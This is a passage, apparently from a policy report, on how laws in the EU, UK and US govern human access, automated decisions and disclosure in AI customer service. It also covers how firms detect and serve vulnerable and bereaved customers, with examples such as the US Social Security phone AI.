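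The proposal covers more than access to a person. A firm could not advertise customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't help or giving them wrong answers, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Firms would have to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years and couldn't escape liability by blaming their technology, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation within two years. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) says the rule would not cover airlines and national banks, but National Law Review says it is unsettled whether banks would be covered. The city has scheduled a hearing for 18 December, so the final rule may differ.

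Critics of the proposal have asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that staff who must follow a script or have no authority may not solve it either. The Alibaba copilot experiment supports him, since the copilot didn't reduce repeat contacts, apparently because it gave advisers no more authority. None of these rights to reach a person requires the firm to give that person any power to change the outcome.

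EU law gives a narrower right to people who buy financial services online or by phone. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot or other online tool can insist on a person before signing the contract. After signing, the customer has this right only "in justified cases". Examples in the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2023) include renewals, major difficulties and a need for further explanation of the terms. The person must use the same language as the pre-contract information, and the firm must prove that it explained the product properly.

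The directive's main purpose is to help people understand what they are buying. If a contract begins with an initial agreement, such as one to open a bank account, these rules cover that agreement but not each later transaction, so they would probably do little for a widow trying to close an account her husband opened years ago.

The Dutch consumer and data protection regulators went further in October 2025, taking the position that customers must always be able to reach a person. They also asked the European Commission to write clear rules on chatbots into its planned Digital Fairness Act.

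All these rules allow an autopilot only if the customer can reach a person, at least during business hours. But the customer has to ask, and someone who is quietly unhappy or grieving may never do so. Commercial terms can also influence how readily a system hands a conversation to a person. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This spares firms from paying when the AI fails, but Zendesk earns more when its AI doesn't hand the conversation over.

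### Limits on automated decisions

Even a customer who reaches a person quickly may find that software has already refused the request. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing someone a £5 voucher would not normally be significant enough.

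A firm may still automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Conditions are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

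The UK has already moved in that direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with rules in force since February 2026. Firms can now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three grounds, though tight limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell customers about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

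#### When a copilot's advice becomes the decision

A copilot nominally leaves the decision to an employee, as when a bank's copilot scores overdraft applications and an adviser signs each refusal. Whether these rules legally apply depends on what the employee actually does.

1. The refusal matters enough to the customer to come under Article 22.
2. The software has used the customer's personal data to produce a score and recommend a refusal.
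3. The adviser's signature counts as human involvement only if the adviser could have changed the result. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data.
4. If the adviser routinely applies the recommendation without any real influence on the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated.
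5. The bank must then have one of the three grounds for automating the decision and provide the safeguards that go with it.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and argued that its business customers made the decisions.

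The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA could then withhold its method and the lender generally couldn't explain a score that another company had calculated.

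SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the judgment doesn't directly settle what happens when a bank's own software advises its staff. But the reasoning could easily be extended to that case. A firm shouldn't be able to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the software's recommendations without questioning them. Although he was interpreting a contract, Judge Drozd took a similar view of Cigna's health plans when he refused to treat pushing a button as a medical director's decision.

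How often staff agree with the AI is poor evidence of whether they are really reviewing its decisions. Suppose software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 30 are wrong. An adviser who reads every file and finds 20 of the mistakes agrees with the software 98% of the time, while one who approves every refusal without opening a file agrees 100% of the time. A regulator would learn more from the information each adviser saw, the time they had, whether they could overrule the software without a penalty, and how many errors planted as a test they caught.

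A firm whose advisers approve everything the AI suggests pays for their time but prevents few errors, and it may still have all the legal duties that apply to an autopilot design.

Grant-only authority reduces the problem, because people seldom contest an approval and a person makes every refusal. The problem remains if the AI recommends a refusal and the reviewer just signs it. An approval on worse terms, such as half the credit limit the customer asked for, may also be a significant decision.

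#### Laws that also cover copilots

Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, so it can apply to a copilot even when a person has the final say. Under rules adopted on 19 November 2026, the law applies to loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Firms must tell customers when they use such technology, give them more information within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let them correct wrong data.

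Customers can also ask for meaningful human review, but only where this is commercially reasonable. The rules take account of the possible harm, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available, similar to the comparison in the break-even formula. A firm that refuses a review on these grounds needs specific evidence. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

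At a hearing in October, businesses and consumer groups disagreed about how the rules should treat cases where AI and an independent human reviewer reach the same answer. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers wanted to test whether the firm had relied on the AI, while others supported presuming that certain kinds of AI output had influenced the decision. Speakers also asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Quality is the better measure because a good reviewer should leave a correct decision alone, though it is harder for an outsider to check.

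A firm can get closer to independent review by having the adviser record a decision before seeing the AI's. If the two agree, the firm can show that the adviser didn't copy the AI's answer.

The EU's AI Act also applies to some copilots. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a firm bases a significant decision on the output of certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. This right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. An adviser who can say only that the system recommended a refusal would not meet that standard.

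### Tasks reserved for people

Some laws require a qualified person for a particular task, however accurate the AI may be.

In August 2025, Illinois limited the provision of therapy to licensed professionals with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as keeping notes. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. But the professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

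The Illinois law therefore allows different modes for different steps of the same service. A clinic could use an autopilot to move an appointment and have an AI draft a treatment plan for a professional to approve, but a professional would have to provide the therapy itself. The ban on detecting emotions would also rule out one of the triggers Alibaba used for escalation. A bank's AI isn't providing therapy when it says it is sorry about a death, but it could come closer to doing so if it then offered a grieving customer several sessions of counselling.

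US states have also restricted how health insurers use AI to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Insurers can still automate approvals, so the law in effect gives AI grant-only authority.

Other states word their rules differently, which matters for copilots. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which could cover a system whose recommendation a doctor merely signs. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Cigna's doctors could hardly have met Arizona's standard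 if they worked as fast as ProPublica reported.

These state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' claims itself, and such plans cover most Americans who have health insurance through a job.

A licensed reviewer also won't necessarily catch errors. The laws are easiest to defend where the professional has information or judgment that the AI lacks, and Arizona's requirement of independent judgment comes closest to ensuring this. If future systems make fewer mistakes than the doctors who check them, compulsory review could make decisions worse. Even then, reviewing only denials would prevent most of the harm to patients, because the doctor could delay or wrongly uphold a refusal but couldn't take away care the AI had approved.

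### Duties about outcomes

The UK's rules for financial firms allow either a copilot or an autopilot. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Their customer support must meet customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers, and must not put unreasonable barriers in their way. A bank can meet these requirements with an autopilot that works well. It can also breach them if callers wait for hours, even when its helpline is staffed entirely by people.

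Firms must also monitor results and look for groups of customers who do worse than others. A low overall error rate would be a weak defence if customers with interpreters fared much worse. Losses to a family rather than the bank also count, because the duty is about outcomes for customers. This makes it harder for a bank to justify an autopilot that saves money only because other people bear the losses from its mistakes.

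A specific person in the firm must be accountable for the service. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager in a bank or insurer has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

This becomes more important as AI moves from assisting staff to acting by itself, the change Mills examined in his July 2026 review. With a copilot, an adviser is responsible for each case and the senior manager for how advisers work. With an autopilot, no adviser has made the individual decision, so the manager has to be able to defend the whole system. Mills's questions about a system's powers and the approvals it needs are a sensible starting point for the manager's records, which should include the answers and evidence that the approvals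 work.

Rules about outcomes suit a technology that changes quickly, but they leave firms unsure how much they must do to comply. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. In the meantime, a firm that chooses an autopilot takes a legal risk that is hard to measure, and one that chooses a copilot may underestimate its own legal risk.

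Ordinary law also makes firms responsible for what their AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer. Adding a person to the process doesn't reduce this liability unless the person prevents the mistake.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A bank that builds its own assistant is the provider. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* gives August 2026 as the starting date. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act didn't change that date for chatbots. Within Article 50, it asked for more time only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content so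 that software can detect it.

Whether a copilot needs a disclosure depends on what the adviser does. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the chatbot duty doesn't apply when AI suggests a reply and a person conducts the conversation, provided the person's involvement is meaningful. Copying and pasting the AI's text isn't enough. Alibaba's advisers sent most of the drafts they used unedited. This alone doesn't prove that their involvement wasn't meaningful, because an adviser can read a draft carefully and find nothing to change. But a European firm with similar records would need other evidence that its advisers did more than pass messages along.

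American disclosure rules differ by state and city. California's AB 1609 forbids large firms from presenting a chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable person would probably be misled. New York City's proposal would require disclosure at the start of every automated interaction, including old-fashioned phone menus. Maine and Utah already have chatbot disclosure laws.

Disclosure is inexpensive, and it leaves firms free to use AI in any mode. It also helps customers use their other rights, because people who think they are already talking to a human adviser have no reason to ask for one. But it doesn't improve the answers customers get, and Kagan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the word "chatbot" puts people off when waits are long. A firm can reduce this effect by telling customers, in the same message, how to reach a person and how long that will take.

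### Which modes the rules allow

The table gives the position in early December 2026. A firm often has to follow several of these rules in the same contact.

| Rule and status | Modes allowed | What the firm must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609: from 1 January 2027 | Any with a way to a person during business hours | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day; disclosure if customers might mistake the AI for a person |
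| New York City rule: proposed | Any with a way to a person | One-step transfer, or instructions for getting help later if nobody is free; disclosure; three years of records |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025: firms must comply by 28 December 2026 | Any with a way to a person | A person on request at any moment, with a three-minute target; sector rules come first in finance |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673: applied since 19 June 2026 | Any with a way to a person, for financial contracts made at a distance | A person before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards |
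| GDPR Article 22: in force | Copilot with meaningful review; autopilot for significant decisions only on one of three grounds | Safeguards, normally including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: new rules in force since February 2026 | Any, with tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data | For significant automated decisions: information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
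| Colorado's law on automated decisions: due 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted by a court | Any | Notice, information after an unfavourable decision, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: certain high-risk systems | Any, including copilots | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Illinois therapy law: in force | Staff alone for therapy; draft and approve for treatment plans; AI for administration | A licensed professional |
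| Health insurance laws in California, Texas and Arizona: in force | Autopilot for approvals; a qualified person for denials based on medical necessity | Professional judgment on each denial; the exact limits on AI vary by state |
| UK Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime: in force | Any that delivers good outcomes | Support without unreasonable barriers, monitoring of results, and a responsible senior manager |
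| EU AI Act, Article 50, chatbot duty: from August 2026 | Any | Disclosure of direct contact with AI, unless it is obvious |

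## Vulnerable customers

The UK's Consumer Duty lets a firm serve vulnerable customers with either a copilot or an autopilot, as long as those customers get good outcomes. Having a person serve all of them isn't necessarily the safe choice, because about half of all adults are vulnerable by the regulator's definition, and many of them can do most of what they want without help.

### How many people are vulnerable

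The FCA sorts the personal circumstances that make customers especially susceptible to harm into four drivers. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), with 17,950 respondents, gives the latest estimate of how many UK adults each driver affects:

| Driver | What it covers | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Little ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock | 26% |
| Life events | A bereavement, job loss, relationship breakdown or similar event in the past year | 20% |
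| Capability | Little knowledge of money or confidence in managing it, or weak digital or language skills | 17% |
| Health | An illness or disability that greatly limits daily life, or a progressive condition such as cancer | 9% |

49% of adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, down from 52% in 2022. Of these, 37% were affected by two or more drivers of vulnerability. The true share of vulnerable adults is probably slightly higher, because the survey undercounts people who are rarely online and leaves out domestic abuse. Age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. The share was 53% among people aged 18 to 24 and 44% among those over 75, although the undercount is largest among older people.

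### Whether this customer needs a person for this task

If a firm sent every vulnerable customer to a person, staff would handle about half of its contacts. Someone who couldn't pay the rent would then wait behind people who only wanted to know their balance. The firm therefore needs to ask whether each customer needs a person for the task at hand.

The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), based on a survey of 1,500 people and interviews with 20, suggests that the gap between vulnerable and other customers depends heavily on the task. Vulnerable customers failed to find information they needed about as often as others did. But 11% of them had been unable to do something with a product, such as extending a loan or changing their insurance cover, compared with 6% of others.

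The customers interviewed had very different needs. A blind woman, whom the researchers call Bridget, easily uses her phone company's voice recognition system, so a good voice agent could probably handle much of her banking. She has trouble with firms that keep asking her to read out a reference number. Abigail, who has paranoid schizophrenia, had questions about an overdraft that neither her bank's website nor its chatbot answered. She spoke to three employees before she reached one who took the time to explain how much she could borrow and what she would repay. She needed someone to explain the debt patiently, but she may not need a person's help to order a new card.

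Depending on the task, vulnerability can make an error more likely, more harmful, or both. For example, a late payment does more harm to a customer without savings, which raises L in the break-even formula. A customer with a gambling problem may safely let AI change their address, but a person should review their request for a higher overdraft.

### How vulnerability comes to light

**Disclosure** is the simplest way for a firm to learn that a customer is vulnerable, but most customers in vulnerable circumstances don't tell their firms. The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) reports that 42% had disclosed their circumstances to a financial firm, and only 19% had done so because the firm encouraged them. A quarter felt uncomfortable explaining their situation. Among those who weren't comfortable, 37% said they were embarrassed, 24% didn't want different treatment,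 23% feared a worse deal, and 19% didn't know the firm would help.

Vulnerable customers were also more likely to report a negative experience with a financial firm (44%, compared with 33% of other customers). Of those who had disclosed their circumstances, 74% said staff asked the right questions and 58% said the firm took action to support them. People may be more likely to disclose when they expect the firm to be able to help, so these figures don't show that everyone else would do equally well by disclosing.

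A flag on a customer's record can spare them from explaining themselves again. Bridget's banks eventually make adjustments for her, but they don't remember them the next time. But flags can go out of date, since someone who lost a job two years ago may now be earning well.

**Speech and text analysis** can pick up signs of vulnerability that nobody has recorded. The law firm Burness Paull describes a tool from Aveni that analyses calls, either prompting the adviser during the call or checking the recording afterwards. Robbie Homer-Plews of Aveni says that simple keyword tools raise many false alarms, for example by flagging people who joke that they would kill themselves if they missed a lottery win. He is selling a more advanced product, but the problem is real. Even so, a firm should have a person check any such remark, because overlooking a serious one could lead to a death.

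**Transaction patterns** can reveal a problem that the customer hasn't mentioned. A power of attorney is usually sensible planning, but a lawyer at the investment company abrdn told Burness Paull that abrdn would look more closely if one were followed by a rapid sale of all the customer's assets or conflicting instructions from someone else. Patterns like these may be the only sign that a relative is controlling a customer's money.

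### How often a detector is wrong

Suppose a firm receives 100,000 contacts, and 5% need a human agent because of the customer's circumstances. Its detector finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Needs a person | Doesn't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 30% of the flags (4,000 ÷ 13,500) are correct, even though the detector is fairly accurate, because people who don't need help outnumber those who do by 19 to 1.

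Whether this is good enough depends on what the firm does after a flag. If it uses an autopilot and transfers every flagged customer to a person, the transfers cost £54,000 at £4 each, or £13.50 for each customer the detector correctly finds. That is cheap if the person prevents a missed rent payment. At six minutes each, the false alarms also take up 950 hours of staff time, and they will delay the customers who need help unless the firm has enough staff.

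A stricter detector might find only half of the people who need help but wrongly flag only 2% of the rest. About 57% of its flags would be right, which would look much better on a manager's report. It would save £36,400 in transfers but miss another 1,500 people, so it would be the better choice only if each missed person costs less than about £24.

#### When a flag only alerts an adviser

With a copilot, the customer is already talking to an adviser, so the flag can prompt the adviser to ask a question, such as whether the customer would like more time. If each false alarm takes 15 seconds, all 9,500 take about 40 hours instead of 950 hours. The firm can therefore use a more sensitive detector, and the adviser may notice some of the 1,000 people it misses.

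But advisers who find that seven alerts in ten are wrong may start dismissing them. They may also stop listening for signs of trouble when no alert appears, which is the less visible form of automation bias. The alerts also add little expense only because the firm already pays for an adviser on all 100,000 contacts. An autopilot could ask customers whether they would like to speak to a person, which is less expensive than transferring them automatically. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary question, though an embarrassed customer may say no.

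Firms can count false alarms because staff see them, but to find the people the detector missed, firms have to check contacts it didn't flag. In this example, only about 12 in every 1,000 unflagged contacts would involve a missed person, so a small sample could easily contain none and make the detector look as if it misses no one.

### What a firm may do with the information

A detector has to process information about every customer to find the few who need help, some of it about their health. In March 2026, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued a joint statement explaining how firms can do this lawfully (FCA and ICO, 2026). They say that data protection law doesn't stop firms from supporting vulnerable customers. In one of their examples, a firm analysed transactions and chats to give customers a vulnerability score, which it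 used to adjust their support.

The law requires a firm using health information to have a lawful basis, as with any personal data, and to meet a separate condition, such as the customer's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Protecting the economic well-being of people at risk can meet the public interest condition. However, Murray Cree, a partner at Burness Paull, says firms can rely on this only when it would be unreasonable to expect them to get consent, for example because the customer lacks mental capacity. A firm that listens to every call for signs of illness would find it hard to argue that this applies to most callers.

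The firm must also tell customers what it uses the information for, collect no more than it needs, keep it accurate and delete it when it is no longer necessary. Before it processes health data on a large scale, it has to assess the risks to customers' privacy.

A firm can collect less by recording what the customer needs and leaving out the diagnosis. The note "Send large print and don't ask her to read out numbers" would help Bridget more than "blind". A note about needs may still reveal a health condition, so the firm has to protect it, but it shows staff and AI what to do and exposes less if it leaks.

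The limits on significant automated decisions probably don't cover sending a customer to a different team. A sensible rule is therefore that an autopilot may use a vulnerability flag to offer help, but only a person may refuse or restrict something because of the flag. This applies grant-only authority to personal information.

Collecting too little information can also harm vulnerable customers. The FCA and ICO describe a lender that compared its rejections with the support needs applicants had reported. The lender found that its software was automatically declining many people with mobility needs because their main income came from benefits, and it reviewed the policy. Without the information on support needs, the lender might never have noticed the problem.

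### When digital banking tools fail

The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) gives the most direct figures on what happens when these tools fail. The association, a membership body for the payments industry, commissioned the pollster Opinium to survey 2,000 UK adults online in April 2026. Among vulnerable customers, 17% had left a banking or payment task incomplete because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them, compared with 5% of others. Of the vulnerable customers whose task had failed, 27% abandoned it altogether, and 14% reported a financial effect, such as a missed payment.

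The association's comparison of this 14% with 1.5% of other customers is unreliable. About 820 respondents weren't vulnerable, and 5% of them, or about 41, had a task fail. Since 1.5% of 41 is less than one person, the 1.5% may be a share of all 820. If so, the comparable figure for vulnerable customers is 17% × 14%, or about 2.4%, and the gap is much smaller than it looks.

The gap between 17% and 5% is more reliable, but AI may not be the main cause. The question covered all digital tools, and vulnerable customers used many of them more than others did, so they had more chances to run into trouble. Heavy use may also explain why 18% of people under 35 reported a failed task but only 6% of those aged 65 and over. The survey classed 59% of adults as vulnerable, including 38% for health reasons alone, so it evidently used a wider measure than the FCA's own survey. It was also conducted online,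 so it left out people who can't use the internet.

The most useful finding for routing is that failure rose with the number of drivers of vulnerability, from 10% of people with one driver to 18% with two and 37% with three. A firm that records vulnerability only as yes or no can't see this difference. Vulnerable customers' most requested improvement was easier access to a person, though only 39% chose it, compared with 28% of other customers. One respondent reported that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney.

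### The US Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people. In April 2025, it put an AI agent on its national phone line, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. The agent asks callers how it can help, and they can try to bypass it by saying "agent".

The Social Security Administration's results look excellent at first sight. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, the agency's AI answers 74 common questions. Automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. Staff and automation together served 65% more callers, and the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September.

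But the AI accounts for only part of the improvement. In July 2025, the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the phone line each day, and the average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The rise in automated calls may also look larger than it was, because until April the agency counted automated responses instead of calls.

The average speed of answer also makes the service look faster than it was for most callers who wanted a person, because the agency counts people who immediately accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that over the year, callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average and those who chose a callback waited almost two hours. By September, these waits had fallen to 19 minutes and about an hour. Newsroom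 America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) uses the same misleading measure when it gives the agency's average speed of answer for the 2026 fiscal year as 5.6 minutes.

Nobody knows how many of the automated calls solved the caller's problem. The agency surveys callers after they speak to an employee, and 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact. It doesn't offer this survey to people who spoke only to the automated system. Nextgov reports that between May and September 2025, nearly 4 million people hung up on that system before getting help. Some may have found what they needed elsewhere, but others may have gone without a benefit.

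The failed calls show why vulnerable people may be worse off. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, made about 25 informal test calls. In some, the AI couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for widows and other survivors. In others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a father who knew what to ask because he had once worked for the agency. He asked how to prevent overpayments to his son, which the government might later reclaim, but the AI kept giving him stock answers to other questions.

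Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the AI had improved dramatically since its launch, but that many of her clients with mental health or cognitive problems need a trained person to help them work out and explain what they want. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (2026), Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 benefits specialists in the summer of 2025, who said that the agency's changes had been hardest on people with little internet access, unstable housing, or psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. The agency had also cut thousands of jobs and changed its office rules that year, so the interviews can't isolate the AI's effect. Savin and colleagues recommend letting callers bypass the AI and go to an ordinary menu or to staff.

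The agency also has a copilot that frontline employees use every day to search the benefit rules, and it gives answers with links to the exact policy, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. This is probably the better use of AI for a confused caller, because an employee can first find out what the caller is really asking. The agency hasn't published results that would show whether this is true.

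### Where AI may help more than staff

Some customers would rather not talk to a person. Before a lender agrees to a repayment plan, it usually asks for an income and expenditure form, which lists what the customer earns and spends. Rachel Curtis told Burness Paull about a bank customer in crisis over her debts who didn't feel able to complete the form alone. She was too embarrassed to go through it by phone because she expected the adviser to judge her for paying for Netflix.

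Curtis's company, Inicio, built an AI agent to help customers fill in these forms, which typically have about 80 fields. The agent asks for the information in conversation, accepts it in any order, and answers questions along the way. This suits an autopilot well because the customer can correct the form and a person can still decide on the repayment plan. But Curtis gives no figures on how many more people finish the form or how accurate their answers are.

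The FCA's research suggests that software may reduce embarrassment, the most common reason people keep quiet. It won't reassure someone who fears a worse deal, since the firm still gets the information. One man in the interviews hid his gambling addiction from his bank because he assumed the bank would stop him from gambling, and he would have the same reason not to tell its AI. A firm could measure the effect by randomly offering customers AI or a person for the same form and comparing how many finish it and how much they disclose.

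AI also has practical advantages. Social Security's staff answer the phone only on weekdays from 8 am to 7 pm, while its automated services are generally available day and night. An AI can explain an overdraft for the fifth time without sounding tired. That might matter to Abigail, who feels that people "disengage" once they find her hard to talk to. Current models can reply in the customer's language, though a firm should test the quality of the answers in each language before relying on them.

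Some of what customers want from AI is the option to write instead of speak. Lees, a researcher at the charity Money and Mental Health, warns that people may never get help if a phone call is the only way to tell a lender they can't pay. Some find it hard to follow a phone conversation and remember enough of it to make a decision. A written chat can solve this problem whether AI or an adviser is typing. In the FCA's interviews, some customers thought phone staff were just reading from a script, and others got warm, personal help by webchat.

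A bank can therefore let AI answer first and keep the conversation in writing when a person takes over. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes the same charity's test of this at a bank it had advised for years. A mystery shopper told the bank's chatbot that a mental health problem was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot passed them to an adviser, who suggested a specialist team. When the shopper said they weren't comfortable on the phone, the adviser transferred them to the specialists in the same chat, and they didn't have to repeat their story. This was a single test, and the shopper stated the problem outright, which made it easier to detect than a hint would have been.

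## Bereavement

A death is easier to detect than most kinds of vulnerability, because the customer usually reports it. In an FCA survey, 5% of UK adults had lost a close family member in the past year, according to ABC Money's *FCA says some investment firms kept charging advice fees after a death* (2026). The harder part is the series of tasks the firm must then carry out. Simple software could do some of them, but experienced staff regularly fail at others.

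### Five tasks after a death

| Task | What is routine | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the death | Matching a certificate or official record to the customer | Two customers with the same name, a death abroad, or an inquest that delays the certificate |
| Stop letters and payments | Ending marketing, subscriptions and fees for services that have stopped | Payments that keep a home heated or insured |
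| Establish who may act | Checking the identity of the executor named in an undisputed will | No will, rival claimants, or a will that someone may have signed under pressure |
| Release money for urgent bills | Paying a funeral director's invoice from the account | A widow who has no money for food and no documents yet |
| Settle the estate | Adding up balances, preparing forms and paying out as the executor instructs | Debts larger than the estate, or heirs who disagree |

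When **verifying the death**, the bank may accept a false report, or it may doubt a true one and keep a family waiting. Checking official death records electronically should reduce both errors. Some UK life insurers are experimenting with this for straightforward claims, according to the FCA's *Findings of our multi-firm review of life insurers’ bereavement claim process* (2024, updated December 2025). An autopilot could ask for the certificate, compare the details and confirm an exact match, but a near match should go to a person.

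**Stopping payments** is partly safe to automate. For example, an investment firm must stop charging for ongoing advice once it no longer provides any, although it may still charge for holding or managing the investments. If a £200,000 portfolio carries an advice fee of 0.6% a year, each month's delay costs the estate £100. Household bills are harder to automate because a widow's electricity payment may be on the same list as her late husband's gym membership, and a program could follow its procedure correctly and cancel both without comment. AI can identify the essential bills and ask who still lives in the house, but only if its procedure includes those steps.

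**Establishing who may act** is often simple, but a single sentence from the customer can reveal a legal problem. Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), a list that Alaska's court system used to test a chatbot, includes a question about selling a dead father's car, which has a standard answer, and one from somebody who thinks their brother forced their mother to sign her will. Court Leader's longer list includes a case in which the mother died before the family had dealt with the father's estate. A bank can't decide whether a will is valid, so its staff or software must recognise the dispute and avoid paying anyone until the right person or court has settled it.

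Delay does the most harm with **urgent bills**. Grant-only authority would suit some of these requests. Once the bank has verified the death, AI could pay a funeral director or an electricity supplier up to a fixed cap and pass every other request to a person. Paying the supplier directly leaves a dishonest caller with less to gain, though the bank still has to check that the supplier is real. The cap should be modest because a mistaken payment comes out of the heirs' money.

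**Settling the estate** involves a lot of paperwork, so it suits a copilot. *Interior Launches Electronic Probate System to Modernize Trust Estate Services* describes one that the US Department of the Interior built for the estates of American Indian and Alaska Native families. Families can report a death, upload documents and follow the case online. Software extracts, organises and checks what they send, and staff still make the decisions. The department expects shorter delays, but its announcement gives no results.

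### How well people handle these tasks now

Leaving everything in the table's right-hand column to staff protects families only if staff handle it well. The FCA reviewed bereavement services at banks, life insurers and investment firms and found mixed results.

The FCA's 2025 review of banks found strengths as well as the failings already described. Most banks had dedicated bereavement teams, one let customers speak to a specialist by video, and some had forums for complex cases.

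Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Staff didn't always know what to do when a family urgently needed funds, partly because individual employees rarely see such emergencies. Some didn't check the support needs that colleagues had already recorded. Different parts of the same bank kept separate customer records, which made cases harder to follow. Banks also had a legitimate reason to withhold money, since they were trying to prevent fraud and financial abuse. Managers often tracked whether cases met time targets, but a bank can close a case on time without giving the family what it needed.

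Life insurers were slow to pay claims. The FCA collected data from 15 firms with more than 75% of the market. Most took an average of 53 to 122 days from first contact to payment on term insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period. About half the firms paid claims on over-50 plans within 20 days on average. These plans are usually smaller, and many insurers guarantee to accept the claims, so there is less to check.

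Most of the insurers missed some of their own service targets, in some cases for up to a year, and other targets were so loose that the firm was unlikely to miss them. Almost all had trouble recruiting and keeping experienced staff. New employees needed three to six months to learn the work and up to a year to become fully proficient. An AI that escalates every difficult claim to an expert will therefore sometimes do so when no expert is available.

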